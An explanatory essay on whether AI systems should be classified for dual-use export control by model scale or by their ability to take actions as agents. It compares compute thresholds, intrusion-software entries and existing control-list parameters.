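# Action-taking ability or model scale as the basis for classifying AI as dual-use

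## What dual-use classification is and what changes when AI acts

A dual-use item is a product, software or technical knowledge that has both civilian and military or weapons uses. Machine tools, sensors, valves and encryption software can all qualify. Governments generally want their firms to export such items, but they also want to keep some of them out of foreign weapons programmes, so they require an export licence for certain items, destinations and buyers. In classification, an exporter or official works out whether those rules cover a particular item.

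AI systems are hard to place in this scheme. Early rules were based on model scale, mainly training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Since then, developers have connected models to tools, creating systems that operate computers and carry out long tasks. Some governments and researchers therefore want to classify systems by what they can do rather than by their size. Judging whether that would work requires understanding both AI and export control, where officials have decades of experience with simpler machines.

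### Lists, licences and end uses

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013) defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition, in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, is simpler: anything with both a civil and a military use counts, and that includes software and know-how. Read literally, both definitions include lorries and laptops, but the control lists narrow their scope.

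A control list is a government's list of items that need an export licence or cannot be exported at all. Many entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists and put them into national law, each on its own timetable. The group includes Russia but not China. Its *Control Lists* include changes that members agreed in December 2025. A typical entry names a kind of item and gives a control parameter, the measurable property that decides whether a particular item is covered.

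Classification answers only the first of five questions that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* tells exporters to ask: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The item's list entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear non-proliferation, and the exporter looks up each reason against the destination in a table called the Country Chart. An "X" in the cell means the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies. The same machine can therefore need a licence for one country but not for another.

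In practice, requiring a licence for a listed item mainly gives the government a chance to review the deal, and does not amount to a ban. *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a study from inside the bureau, reports that the bureau processed 217 applications to export high-end milling and grinding machines between 2001 and 2007. It approved 184, refused three and returned the other 30, mostly because the applicants had not supplied information that officials had requested.

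Items that fall under the US regulations but aren't on the US list are classed as EAR99. They can usually be exported without a licence, but end-use controls, which require a licence depending on who will use an item and for what, can still apply. In the EU, for instance, an unlisted dual-use item needs authorisation if the buyer intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Such a rule needs no technical threshold, but it works only if somebody knows, or finds out, what the buyer intends.

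### What makes a control parameter workable

A five-axis milling machine shows how a parameter works. A computer moves the cutting tool and the workpiece along three straight axes and two rotary ones at the same time, so the machine can cut complex curved shapes in one go. Manufacturers use such machines to make aircraft parts, engines and medical items. Watts and colleagues also found licence applications to use them for making cattle-insemination equipment and moulds for shoe soles. The same class of machine has military uses, including cutting turbine blades, quiet submarine propellers and parts for nuclear weapons.

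The US entry for these machines, 2B001 in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (1996), as it stood in August 2026, turns on precision. Its parameter is "unidirectional positioning repeatability": roughly, how closely the machine returns to the same point when it approaches from the same direction. For a five-axis mill the entry applies if at least one straight axis achieves

- 0.9 micrometres or better, on an axis shorter than 1 metre;
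- 1.4 micrometres or better, on an axis of at least 1 but less than 4 metres;
- 6.0 micrometres or better, on an axis of 4 metres or more.

The entry also lets a builder test five machines of the same model instead of every machine, measuring each axis under the international standard ISO 230-2:2014 and averaging the results. Suppose the five readings for a short axis are 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 micrometres. The average is 0.9, so the model needs a licence wherever the Country Chart requires one. If the average were 1.5, the entry would not cover the model, but the builder should still reconfirm its accuracy every eighteen months because it would be within 0.7 micrometres of the threshold.

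A good control parameter is one that an exporter can measure before the item leaves the country. The Wassenaar Arrangement's selection criteria, set out in its *Best Practice Documents* (2018), similarly include whether members can write "a clear and objective specification of the item", whether they can control its export effectively, and whether it is available from non-member states. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) puts the point more sceptically, saying that international export control assumes states can know whom to target, control the transfer and define the item. All three assumptions are open to doubt for AI, and the search for a parameter addresses only the last.

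A parameter should also be hard to game. During the Cold War, Western states and Japan banned sales to the Soviet Union of machine tools with three or more independent axes. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, sold a Leningrad shipyard four propeller-milling machines with nine axes after telling the Japanese trade ministry that they were a lesser model with two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controllers and told its own government that they were for less sophisticated machinery. Two years later Toshiba Machine sold four more mills disguised as drilling machines. The rule was clear enough, and anyone who inspected the machines could have counted the axes, but officials relied on paperwork. Each government also saw only half of the system, either the machines or the controllers, and was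 given a harmless account of the other half.

The parameter also has to separate dangerous items from ordinary ones. In 2009 the entry for five-axis mills did this poorly because it counted only axes, and a machine for shoe moulds and a machine for submarine propellers could both have five. Watts and colleagues recommended adding a measure of positioning accuracy while the government worked towards a better measure of capability, such as accuracy throughout the machine's working volume. The present entry combines axis count with precision. It also exempts machines limited to dental prostheses, jewellery parts or crankshafts, which suggests that even a good parameter needs some exceptions.

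Finally, a threshold becomes less useful as the technology it covers spreads. Five-axis machining began as a specialty of industries such as aerospace, but by 2009 China and Taiwan were building mills with linear accuracies comparable to American ones. An old threshold then restricts more ordinary trade and withholds less from the people it was meant to stop. Regulators can revise thresholds, and the European Commission updates the EU lists every year, according to *Dual Use*, a guide from the Austrian economics ministry (BMWET). A yearly revision seems adequate for machine tools, but it is much more limiting for AI, whose capabilities change within months.

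### The same model in a chat window and in a scaffold

Here, a model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step to reduce errors. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the weights in a 2026 analysis as essentially the model's "knowledge". Anyone who has the weights can copy them as a file and, with enough hardware, run the model.

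On its own, a language model only produces text. Suppose the administrator of a small firm asks a model in a chat window to check whether the firm's web server runs software with a known security flaw, and to repair it if so. The model returns instructions, which might include a command that displays the software's version, advice on where the maker publishes security notices, and the usual way to install an update. Nothing has happened to the server yet. The administrator has to type the commands, read the output, and ask the model again if something goes wrong.

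The same model can receive the same request inside a scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In this example, the scaffold has a command line on the server and a web browser, and it sends the model the request with a description of both tools. This time the model outputs a short plan and a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. The tool call here gives the command that displays the version. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the command, adds the result to the text so far, and sends the whole text back to the model.

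The next output calls the browser to open the maker's security notices. The scaffold fetches the page, which lists a flaw in this version. The model then produces a command to back up the settings and install the update. Suppose the installation fails because the disk is full. The error message goes into the text like any other result, and the next output is a command to look for old log files. Once space has been freed and the update installed, another command tests the server. The loop ends when the model writes a report with no tool call in it.

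An agent is a model and its scaffold, which together can take a series of actions towards a goal in this way. The disk error best shows what the loop adds, because the system dealt with a problem that nobody had foreseen or asked about. If the request were instead to break into somebody else's server, the same loop would help an intruder, provided the model was able and willing to comply.

The chat service and the agent use identical weights, because the scaffold reads the weights without altering them. Training compute and parameter count are also the same. A rule based only on the weights must therefore cover both arrangements or neither.

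The weights still matter, because developers train models to use tools and some models are far better at it than others. A tester can therefore put a model into a scaffold and score the result. The score is the model's action-taking capability, meaning its measured ability to complete tasks by using tools, controlling computers or running code. But the score applies to the model and scaffold together, and it can change with the tools, number of steps and computing budget that the tester allows.

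Machine tools offer a partial precedent. Entry 2B001 covers machines that can be equipped with numerical control according to the manufacturer's specifications, whether or not the controller is fitted. A separate entry covers software that turns an electronic device into a controller for more than four simultaneous axes. By analogy, a rule could cover weights that become dangerous when somebody adds a scaffold, or it could cover the scaffold itself. The analogy is imperfect because a mill's maker can say which controllers fit it, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can write a new scaffold at any time. A test before export uses the tools available then, so it may understate what the recipient can later do with the model.

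One objection to the whole distinction is that a patient person can do the scaffold's work by hand, copying commands out of a chat window and pasting the results back in. The software saves labour, time and some skill. That saving is modest for one small repair but substantial for hundreds of attempts running overnight, and much of the case for classifying by action depends on this difference of degree.

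The developer's control also depends on how the model is transferred. If the developer sends the weights abroad, the recipient chooses the scaffold and the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Under service access, the recipient uses the model over a network and never receives the weights. The provider can keep logs, limit the tools or close the account, although the agent may still be acting on computers in another country. Neither kind of transfer passes through a port, and SIPRI notes that authorities see such intangible transfers much less easily than shipments of goods. It adds that enforcement has to rely on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics.

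### Five possible bases for classifying AI

Regulators could base a control on at least five properties. These differ in what someone has to establish before export, and in whether moving a model from a chat window to a scaffold that lets it act changes whether the control applies.

| Basis | What somebody has to establish | Does adding a scaffold change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Model scale | Training compute or number of parameters | No |
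| General capability | Scores on broad tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding | Only if the tests allow tools |
| Action-taking capability | Which tasks, and how long a task, the system completes with tools | Yes |
| Capability in a dangerous field | Performance in, say, cyberattack or weapons biology | Sometimes, depending on the field |
| End use | Who will receive the system, and for what purpose | No, unless the purpose itself requires an agent |

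Scale serves as a stand-in for capability, since a large number of arithmetic operations is not a concern in itself. Its appeal is practical. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, pointed out that computing hardware is physical and easier to trace than data, algorithms and models, which are easy to share and difficult to control. However, the brief tied dual-use risk to what models can do, and noted that the US executive order on AI then in force had defined "dual-use" models by potential capabilities, including helping with biological weapons, exploiting software flaws and self-replicating.

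General capability is closer to the source of concern, but it is a poor way to distinguish models that need controls from those that don't, because a model that performs well on all kinds of tasks is useful to nearly everyone. SIPRI warns that export controls cannot cover all transfers of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. It instead suggests adding specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to control lists and stating more clearly which end uses should trigger a control, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons.

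Action-taking capability is different from capability in a dangerous field, though the two are easy to confuse because some systems, such as an agent that breaks into networks, have both. An agent that reconciles invoices and books travel may complete long tasks very reliably and be of little interest to any weapons programme. A model with no tools might explain to a trained chemist the one step that had been holding up work on a nerve agent. A test of how well the model operates a computer would not measure that risk. The appropriate measure is uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a harmful task with AI help than without it.

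## What existing control lists say about software that acts

Before AI agents existed, governments already controlled software based on what it does to other machines. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added entries for tools that break into computers, then took four years to settle the wording. These entries are the closest precedent for a rule on agents.

### How the lists fit together

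The Wassenaar dual-use list has nine numbered categories, including materials processing (2), computers (4), and telecommunications and information security (5). A letter within each category gives the type of item: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology, which in export control means know-how. Entry 4.A.5 therefore covers a kind of computer equipment. The EU and the United States number it 4A005, and the matching software entry is 4D004.

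The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) combines the Wassenaar list with those of the groups for missiles, nuclear supplies, and chemical and biological weapons. This gives the EU list an extra category, 0, for nuclear items. The United States also usually adopts what Wassenaar members agree, but it often rewords the text to suit its own interests and lists, as Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States* notes.

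National lists lag behind the Wassenaar list. The EU's 2025 text included changes from December 2024, and its successor, in force since 20 November 2026, included those from December 2025. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade-software company AEB, summarises the latest changes, which add chipmaking equipment, integrated circuits, special materials, some information-security libraries and gas-turbine technology. The summary mentions no change to intrusion software, robots or flight control, so the 2025 wording on these appears to remain in force.

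Wassenaar members decide by consensus, which makes it hard to add entries. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions, and that the EU and a growing number of states then adopted controls on the items anyway. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, the EU created a "500" series in 2025 for emerging technologies that the international groups had not agreed to control. States and the EU could adopt an entry for AI agents in the same way, without Russian consent, but exporters in states that did not adopt it would still be free to sell them.

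### Intrusion software

The European Commission's definition of "intrusion software" has two parts, and a program must meet both. First, somebody must have specially designed or modified it to get past a computer's defences. It might avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or defeat protective measures such as sandboxing, which confines a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the machine. Second, the program must do at least one of two things:

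- extract data from a computer or network-capable device, or alter data on it;
- change the normal course of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The definition excludes, among other things, debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and software that owners install to track or recover their equipment. It does not refer to the program's size or the computing power behind it. In this sense, regulators have already defined a class of software by its actions, although the first part of the definition also depends on the designer's purpose.

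However, a program that meets the definition does not need a licence under these entries, which control the tools used to make and operate such programs. The US software entry, as reproduced in Base's *ECCN 4D004* in June 2026, covers software specially designed or modified to generate intrusion software, deliver it to a target or direct it remotely ("command and control"). Entry 4A005 covers systems, equipment and components in the same terms. If a surveillance company sells a police force a console that builds spyware for a suspect's phone, delivers it and directs it to copy messages, the entries cover the console but not the spyware on the phone.

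The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists*, a set of slides, gives two reasons for not controlling intrusion software itself. Every instance of the software is different, which makes it hard to list. Controlling it could also make any infected device an export violation, so a business traveller might break the law by travelling abroad with a laptop that had spyware she didn't know about.

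In 2013 Wassenaar members also agreed to control technology for the "development" of intrusion software. Exporting an unpublished explanation of how to write an exploit (code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw) could therefore require a licence even when exporting the exploit itself did not. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) observe in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the amendment implicitly concerned vulnerabilities and exploits, which had been unregulated until then.

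### Why security researchers objected

Defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw may write a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then send the program and an explanation to the software's maker in another country. The 2013 entries also covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software or for "communication with" it, which could describe equipment a defender uses to study a live sample. In 2015, the digital-rights group Access Now pointed out that the intrusion-software language was broader than other entries in the computers category.

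A draft rule published by the United States in May 2015 would have covered penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find weaknesses in a network (Federal Register, 2015). Companies buy such products to test their own defences. The draft's technology control also included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

The word "proprietary" caused much of the alarm. Published research was exempt, but researchers often report a flaw privately so that its maker can fix it before criminals find out. The draft therefore put a heavier burden on private reporting than on publication, even though private reporting is more careful. Academic researchers told the government that the draft would control their private research communications and could cut off their access to industry's technical information.

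The United States did not bring the draft into force. According to the law firm WSGR, concerns in the public comments led to a renegotiation at the 2017 Wassenaar meeting. The members made three main changes, which the United States adopted in 2021 and which *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools* describes as limits on the rule's scope:

- The phrase "command and control" replaced the broader references to operation and communication, to target tools suited to malicious use.
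- The technology controls no longer covered certain exchanges for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident.
- The software entry no longer covered products designed for, and limited to, basic updates and upgrades. An update tool also sends instructions to distant computers and changes what they run, so without this exclusion an exporter might have had to argue about whether it was a delivery system.

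Eight years after the first Wassenaar agreement, the Bureau of Industry and Security also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows many of the newly listed items to be exported without an individual licence. The original definition had described harmful actions fairly accurately, but it took most of that time to distinguish them from the same actions done for defence. A rule on agents would face this problem across a much wider range of work.

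### Entries that use autonomy or function

Several other parts of the lists describe what an item does, and sometimes whether it acts by itself. The wording in the first row comes from *New controls on cybersecurity items*, the law firm Akin Gump's table of the US entries. The other three rows use definitions from the EU list.

| Item | What it has to do | What keeps the wording narrow |
|---|---|---|
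| Network surveillance system (5A001.j) | Search by personal identifiers and map "the relational network of an individual" or group, among other functions | It must perform all the listed functions; systems specially designed for marketing or network quality are exempt |
| Active flight control system (Category 7) | Prevent unwanted motion or structural loads by "autonomously processing outputs from multiple sensors" and issuing commands | It concerns only aircraft and missiles |
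| Robot (Categories 2 and 8) | Be "multifunctional", position objects in three dimensions and have "user accessible programmability" | It needs at least three servo-devices, and manipulators that work only under manual or remote control do not count |
| Missile (several categories) | Fly as a complete rocket or unmanned aerial vehicle system | It must be able to carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km |

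The flight-control definition describes a loop much like an agent's, in which the system takes in readings, processes them without human intervention, and sends commands that change what happens next. But its purpose is fixed, so an engineer can establish from the design whether it prevents unwanted motion in an aircraft, without testing it on thousands of unrelated tasks.

The definition of a robot comes closer to describing a general-purpose agent because it requires versatility. It excludes an arm that a person steers throughout and one that repeats a sequence set by mechanical stops. An arm that users can reprogram electronically counts as a robot if it meets the other conditions. A robot needs a licence, however, only if it also meets the conditions of an entry that uses the word.

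The missile definition covers unmanned aircraft based on their payload and range. A better autopilot may make an aircraft far more useful to an army, but it affects classification under this definition only if it lets the aircraft carry more or fly further.

The lists also contain a measure that resembles model scale. "Adjusted Peak Performance" is an adjusted count of the high-precision additions and multiplications a computer can perform per second. It therefore describes a machine's speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. Regulators are thus used to both kinds of parameter and choose between them according to the item. These definitions don't include a threshold for how much varied work a system can complete unsupervised, whether expressed as a success rate or as the length of a task.

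### Published and mass-market software

Software that matches a control entry may still be exempt because of how its maker distributes it. The European Commission's General Software Note overrides the software entries in Categories 1 to 9. It exempts software that shops sell from stock without restriction, including online, if users can install it without substantial help from the supplier. It also exempts software "in the public domain", which in export control means that anyone may pass it on freely, even if it is still under copyright.

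This second exemption matters most for AI. Model weights and scaffolds that are put online for anyone to download and share generally fall outside the software entries, however capable the model becomes inside a scaffold. Some developers release weights under licences that limit who may use them or pass them on, and it is less clear that the exemption covers these. The know-how entries have a similar exemption for public information, and another for basic scientific research.

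A company may therefore need a licence to give its weights only to customers it has vetted, but not to give the same weights to everyone. This is a problem for anyone who wants the lists to limit the spread of dangerous capability. The practical reason for the difference is that a licence requirement achieves little once a buyer can download the file. But the developer then makes the most important decision, which is whether to publish at all.

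The retail exemption is harder to apply to AI. An agent that customers buy online and install themselves could qualify, but one that the supplier's engineers spend months adapting to a customer's network probably could not. When the provider offers access as a service, the customer may install nothing and the weights are not sent abroad, so it is unclear whether any software has been exported that would need the exemption.

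Regulators can withhold the retail exemption from a class of software that worries them, as they have with encryption. The General Software Note does not extend the exemption to information-security software in Category 5. Under a further note, exporters must assess information-security functions even when they are only one component of another product. Regulators could treat an agent's ability to attack networks the same way and have exporters assess it in any product that contains it. They would first have to decide how much of that ability counts, because a general model has some of it without any separate component that an exporter could identify.

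### Which AI models the lists can reach

An AI model can fall under current control lists as software or as technology, according to Kolja Brockmann's 2026 analysis for SIPRI. A scaffold is clearly software, because the EU list defines a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that is convertible into that form. Weights fit this definition less well because they are numbers that another program reads. They might instead count as technical data, a form of technology that includes models, formulae and engineering designs.

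Software that no entry names directly is controlled only if it was specially designed or modified for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item, and the EU definition limits this to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance or function. Both tests depend on a link to something already on the list, which a high score on a test of general ability does not establish.

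SIPRI suggests looking for that link at each stage of a model's development. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would usually fail the "required" test, even if the finished model passed. Training data shows the link more clearly, because people select and label it for a purpose. If a company labels thousands of underwater recordings and trains a model on them so that a listed sonar can recognise submarines, both the labels and the model are linked to the sonar. Many arms producers prepare such data themselves or commission it, which makes classification easier.

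General-purpose models provide much less evidence for classification, because their developers train them for many kinds of work. SIPRI adds that some states apply the "specially designed" test more strictly than others, so an exporter could get different answers in two countries. It recommends that governments publish guidance on both tests, and that any new entries for sensitive AI technologies include technical parameters for models and training data. End-use controls can still apply to an unlisted model.

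US controls have been similarly narrow. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, found that they had focused on the hardware that runs AI, while the software controls applied only to niche models whose weights were not public. The broadest attempt to control model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

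### Would the intrusion-software entries cover a coding agent?

Suppose a company sells an agent that writes and maintains software. The agent can read a large program, run commands, test its changes and try again when something fails. In the company's own tests, it also finds security flaws and writes working exploits for some of them. A foreign bank wants the weights and the scaffold on its own servers. Because the contract forbids the bank to pass them on and the company's engineers will install them, neither the public-domain nor the retail exemption is likely to apply.

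The agent routinely changes data on computers, so it meets the second part of the intrusion-software definition. It does not meet the first part, because the developer did not specially design or modify it to evade monitoring tools or defeat protective measures. Even if it met both parts, being intrusion software would not be enough for the entries to cover it.

The agent could more plausibly be controlled as a tool for making or delivering such software. It can write an exploit, send it to another machine and direct what happens there, which matches generation, delivery, and command and control. But 4D004 requires special design or modification for those purposes, and the developer built this agent for ordinary programming. It is also hard to argue that the weights are controlled as know-how. General programming ability helps with writing exploits, but the weights support almost every other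 kind of programming too, so they hardly seem "peculiarly responsible" for exploits.

On the ordinary reading, the intrusion-software entries do not cover the agent. A strict national authority might disagree if the developer had deliberately trained the model on large numbers of exploits, even if exploitation was only one of many skills it was taught. The entries set no threshold for how much such training counts as special modification.

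Small changes to the product could reverse the answer. If the developer retrained the model specifically to produce exploits that antivirus software misses, the new version would look specially modified for generating intrusion software. If another company wrote a scaffold for managing spyware on hundreds of phones, 4D004 would cover the scaffold, even if the model inside it were mediocre. The general-purpose weights could still be exported separately without a licence under this entry, and the recipient could combine them with the scaffold.

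A penetration-testing agent is more likely to be controlled than the coding agent, because its maker designed it to attack networks, with the owner's permission, and may have built in the means to deliver exploits and control compromised machines. The 2017 exclusions cover simple update tools and certain exchanges of know-how, but do not exempt testing products as a class. The US licence exception may spare the maker from applying for a licence, but the product can still be on the list. A tool sold to defenders can therefore need more paperwork than a general agent that is better at breaking into the same network.

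## Model scale as the dividing line

Whether the intrusion-software entries cover a coding agent depends on what its developer designed it for. A rule based on model scale applies regardless of purpose, to every model that took more than a set number of operations to train. The United States and the European Union wrote several such rules between 2023 and 2025. Only one controlled the export of model weights, and the US government never enforced it.

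### The thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, calls this "the first living example" of a compute threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because a small specialised model might already help somebody design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

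The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, though it may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the number of business users, and test results that take account of the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. EU law therefore already treats the ability to act as a reason for concern, but Annex XIII does not specify a level of autonomy at which the duties begin.

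Other rules used the same kind of number for different purposes, and 10^26 also figures in China's 2026 measures.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows above it | Export control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Reports to the government | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | No |
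| US Treasury rule on outbound investment (2024) | 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for biological-sequence models; 10^23 for notification | A ban on certain US investments in Chinese AI, or a duty to notify them | No, it controls money |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | 10^26 operations, closed weights only | A licence to export the weights | Yes |
| California's frontier AI act (2025) | 10^26 operations | Published safety information | No |
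| US chip rule (November 2026) | 12,000,000 units of data-centre processing performance | A licence to supply the chips | Yes, for hardware |

A European developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has duties when it offers the model in the EU, but it can sell the same weights to a buyer in Asia without an export licence unless an ordinary control-list entry or an end-use control applies.

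### The one control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the US export control list. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the entry would initially cover closed weights (those the developer has not published) from models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The letter E classified weights as technology rather than software, while older entries leave unclear which of the two they are.

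AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required a licence for every destination. Officials were to deny licences by default for any buyer headquartered outside a group of 19 countries that included the United States, while a licence exception allowed most transfers to companies from those countries. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad in a data centre with controlled US chips.

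Officials partly had agents in mind. In the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), they observed that better models could support agents that interact with digital and physical systems, and could let laypeople write code or operate scientific tools that once required specialist skill. They also named cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Yet the control parameter was the number of training operations, which does not change when a model is given tools.

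The threshold could also move as published models improved. The entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance. If matching that published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, since withholding it would achieve little. This was a sensible way to keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but it gave up much of the simplicity that makes compute attractive as a measure. The number of operations a developer needs depends on its methods, and companies keep their best methods secret. An exporter in doubt could ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to confirm the classification.

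The rule placed almost no limits on access to models as a service. Approved data centres abroad needed permission to train a controlled model, but they could let customers use one over a network. A foreign customer could therefore have paid to use an agent built on model weights that it could not buy.

After protests from industry and allied governments, the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The formal rescission in November 2026 deleted entry 4E091 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026), leaving the US list without a compute threshold for model weights.

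### From weights to chips

The November 2026 rule addressed hardware instead. The United States already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies based in China, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The bureau had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau took a similar view of software hosted on a US server, provided foreign users could not download it.

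Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered customers are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting requirements.

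Like Adjusted Peak Performance on the older lists, this threshold measures speed. One unit is a trillion operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers used. With 16-bit numbers, 12,000,000 units equal 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, a developer would need more than four years of continuous computing to reach 10^26 operations. So the limit is far below what a developer would want for training a model of that size, and it also restricts customers who only want to run finished models. The Bureau of Industry and Security intended this, since its stated concern is computing power for "training or running" advanced models. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

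The rule can therefore limit how many copies of an agent a Chinese company runs on rented chips, but it does not stop the company from obtaining the weights.

### How to count training operations

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

**training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or a piece of a word. During training, the model predicts each token, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many operations, or four per parameter, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

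Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations, just under the 10^26 threshold. The model would cross the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens, but nobody would expect a model trained on 42 trillion tokens to be noticeably more dangerous than one trained on 41 trillion. Every threshold has this problem, including those for milling machines. Under the EU's rule, the same model would cross the threshold at about 4.2 trillion tokens.

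Parameter count and training compute can also rank models differently. Many recent models have a design called mixture of experts that uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time would need 9.6 × 10^24 operations to train on 40 trillion tokens. It would have more than twice as many parameters as the first model but need only a tenth of the compute, and it would fall just below the EU threshold.

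The formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. If this stage added 5% to the operations used to pretrain the 400-billion-parameter model, the total would reach 1.008 × 10^26. A rule must therefore specify which stages count. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the generation of artificial training data, and California's act includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

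### The case for compute

Pistillo and colleagues begin by observing that models trained with more compute generally perform better, and occasionally improve by surprisingly large amounts. Heim and Koessler similarly argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute was the most suitable metric then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny.

Much of the appeal of a scale threshold is that developers can know in advance whether a model will cross it. They choose the number of parameters and training tokens before training starts, so they can notify a regulator months ahead. The maker of a milling machine, by contrast, has to build several machines and measure them to find out. Tests of an AI model's capabilities also can't be run until the model exists, and by then someone may already have stolen or leaked the weights.

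Compute is also closely tied to cost. Training runs near 10^26 operations need large numbers of specialised chips and many millions of dollars, so the rule spares universities and small companies. The final version of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, covered models only if their training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

Finally, the number is objective. Two national authorities with the same records should get the same answer, which isn't true of the "specially designed" test in current export lists.

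Pistillo and colleagues consider it an advantage that a regulator can verify compute after training, but verification depends on records that may be unavailable. An inspector who has only the weights can count the parameters but not the training tokens, and so must rely on the developer's logs or on evidence about its chips and how long they ran. A domestic regulator can demand such evidence. An export official looking at weights that a company trained abroad may have little more than the company's word, much as Norwegian and Japanese officials had only paperwork for the Toshiba-Kongsberg machines.

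### Why equal compute can mean unequal capability

Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, an open model with 180 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, easily outperformed it. By the formula above, Llama also took less than a fifth as much compute to train, about 7 × 10^23 operations for its 15 trillion tokens compared with about 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon's 3.5 trillion.

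Better methods explain much of this because they reach the same performance with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this saving a "compute efficiency gain". Multiplying actual training compute by the gain gives "effective compute", which is closer to what a regulator cares about than the raw number of operations.

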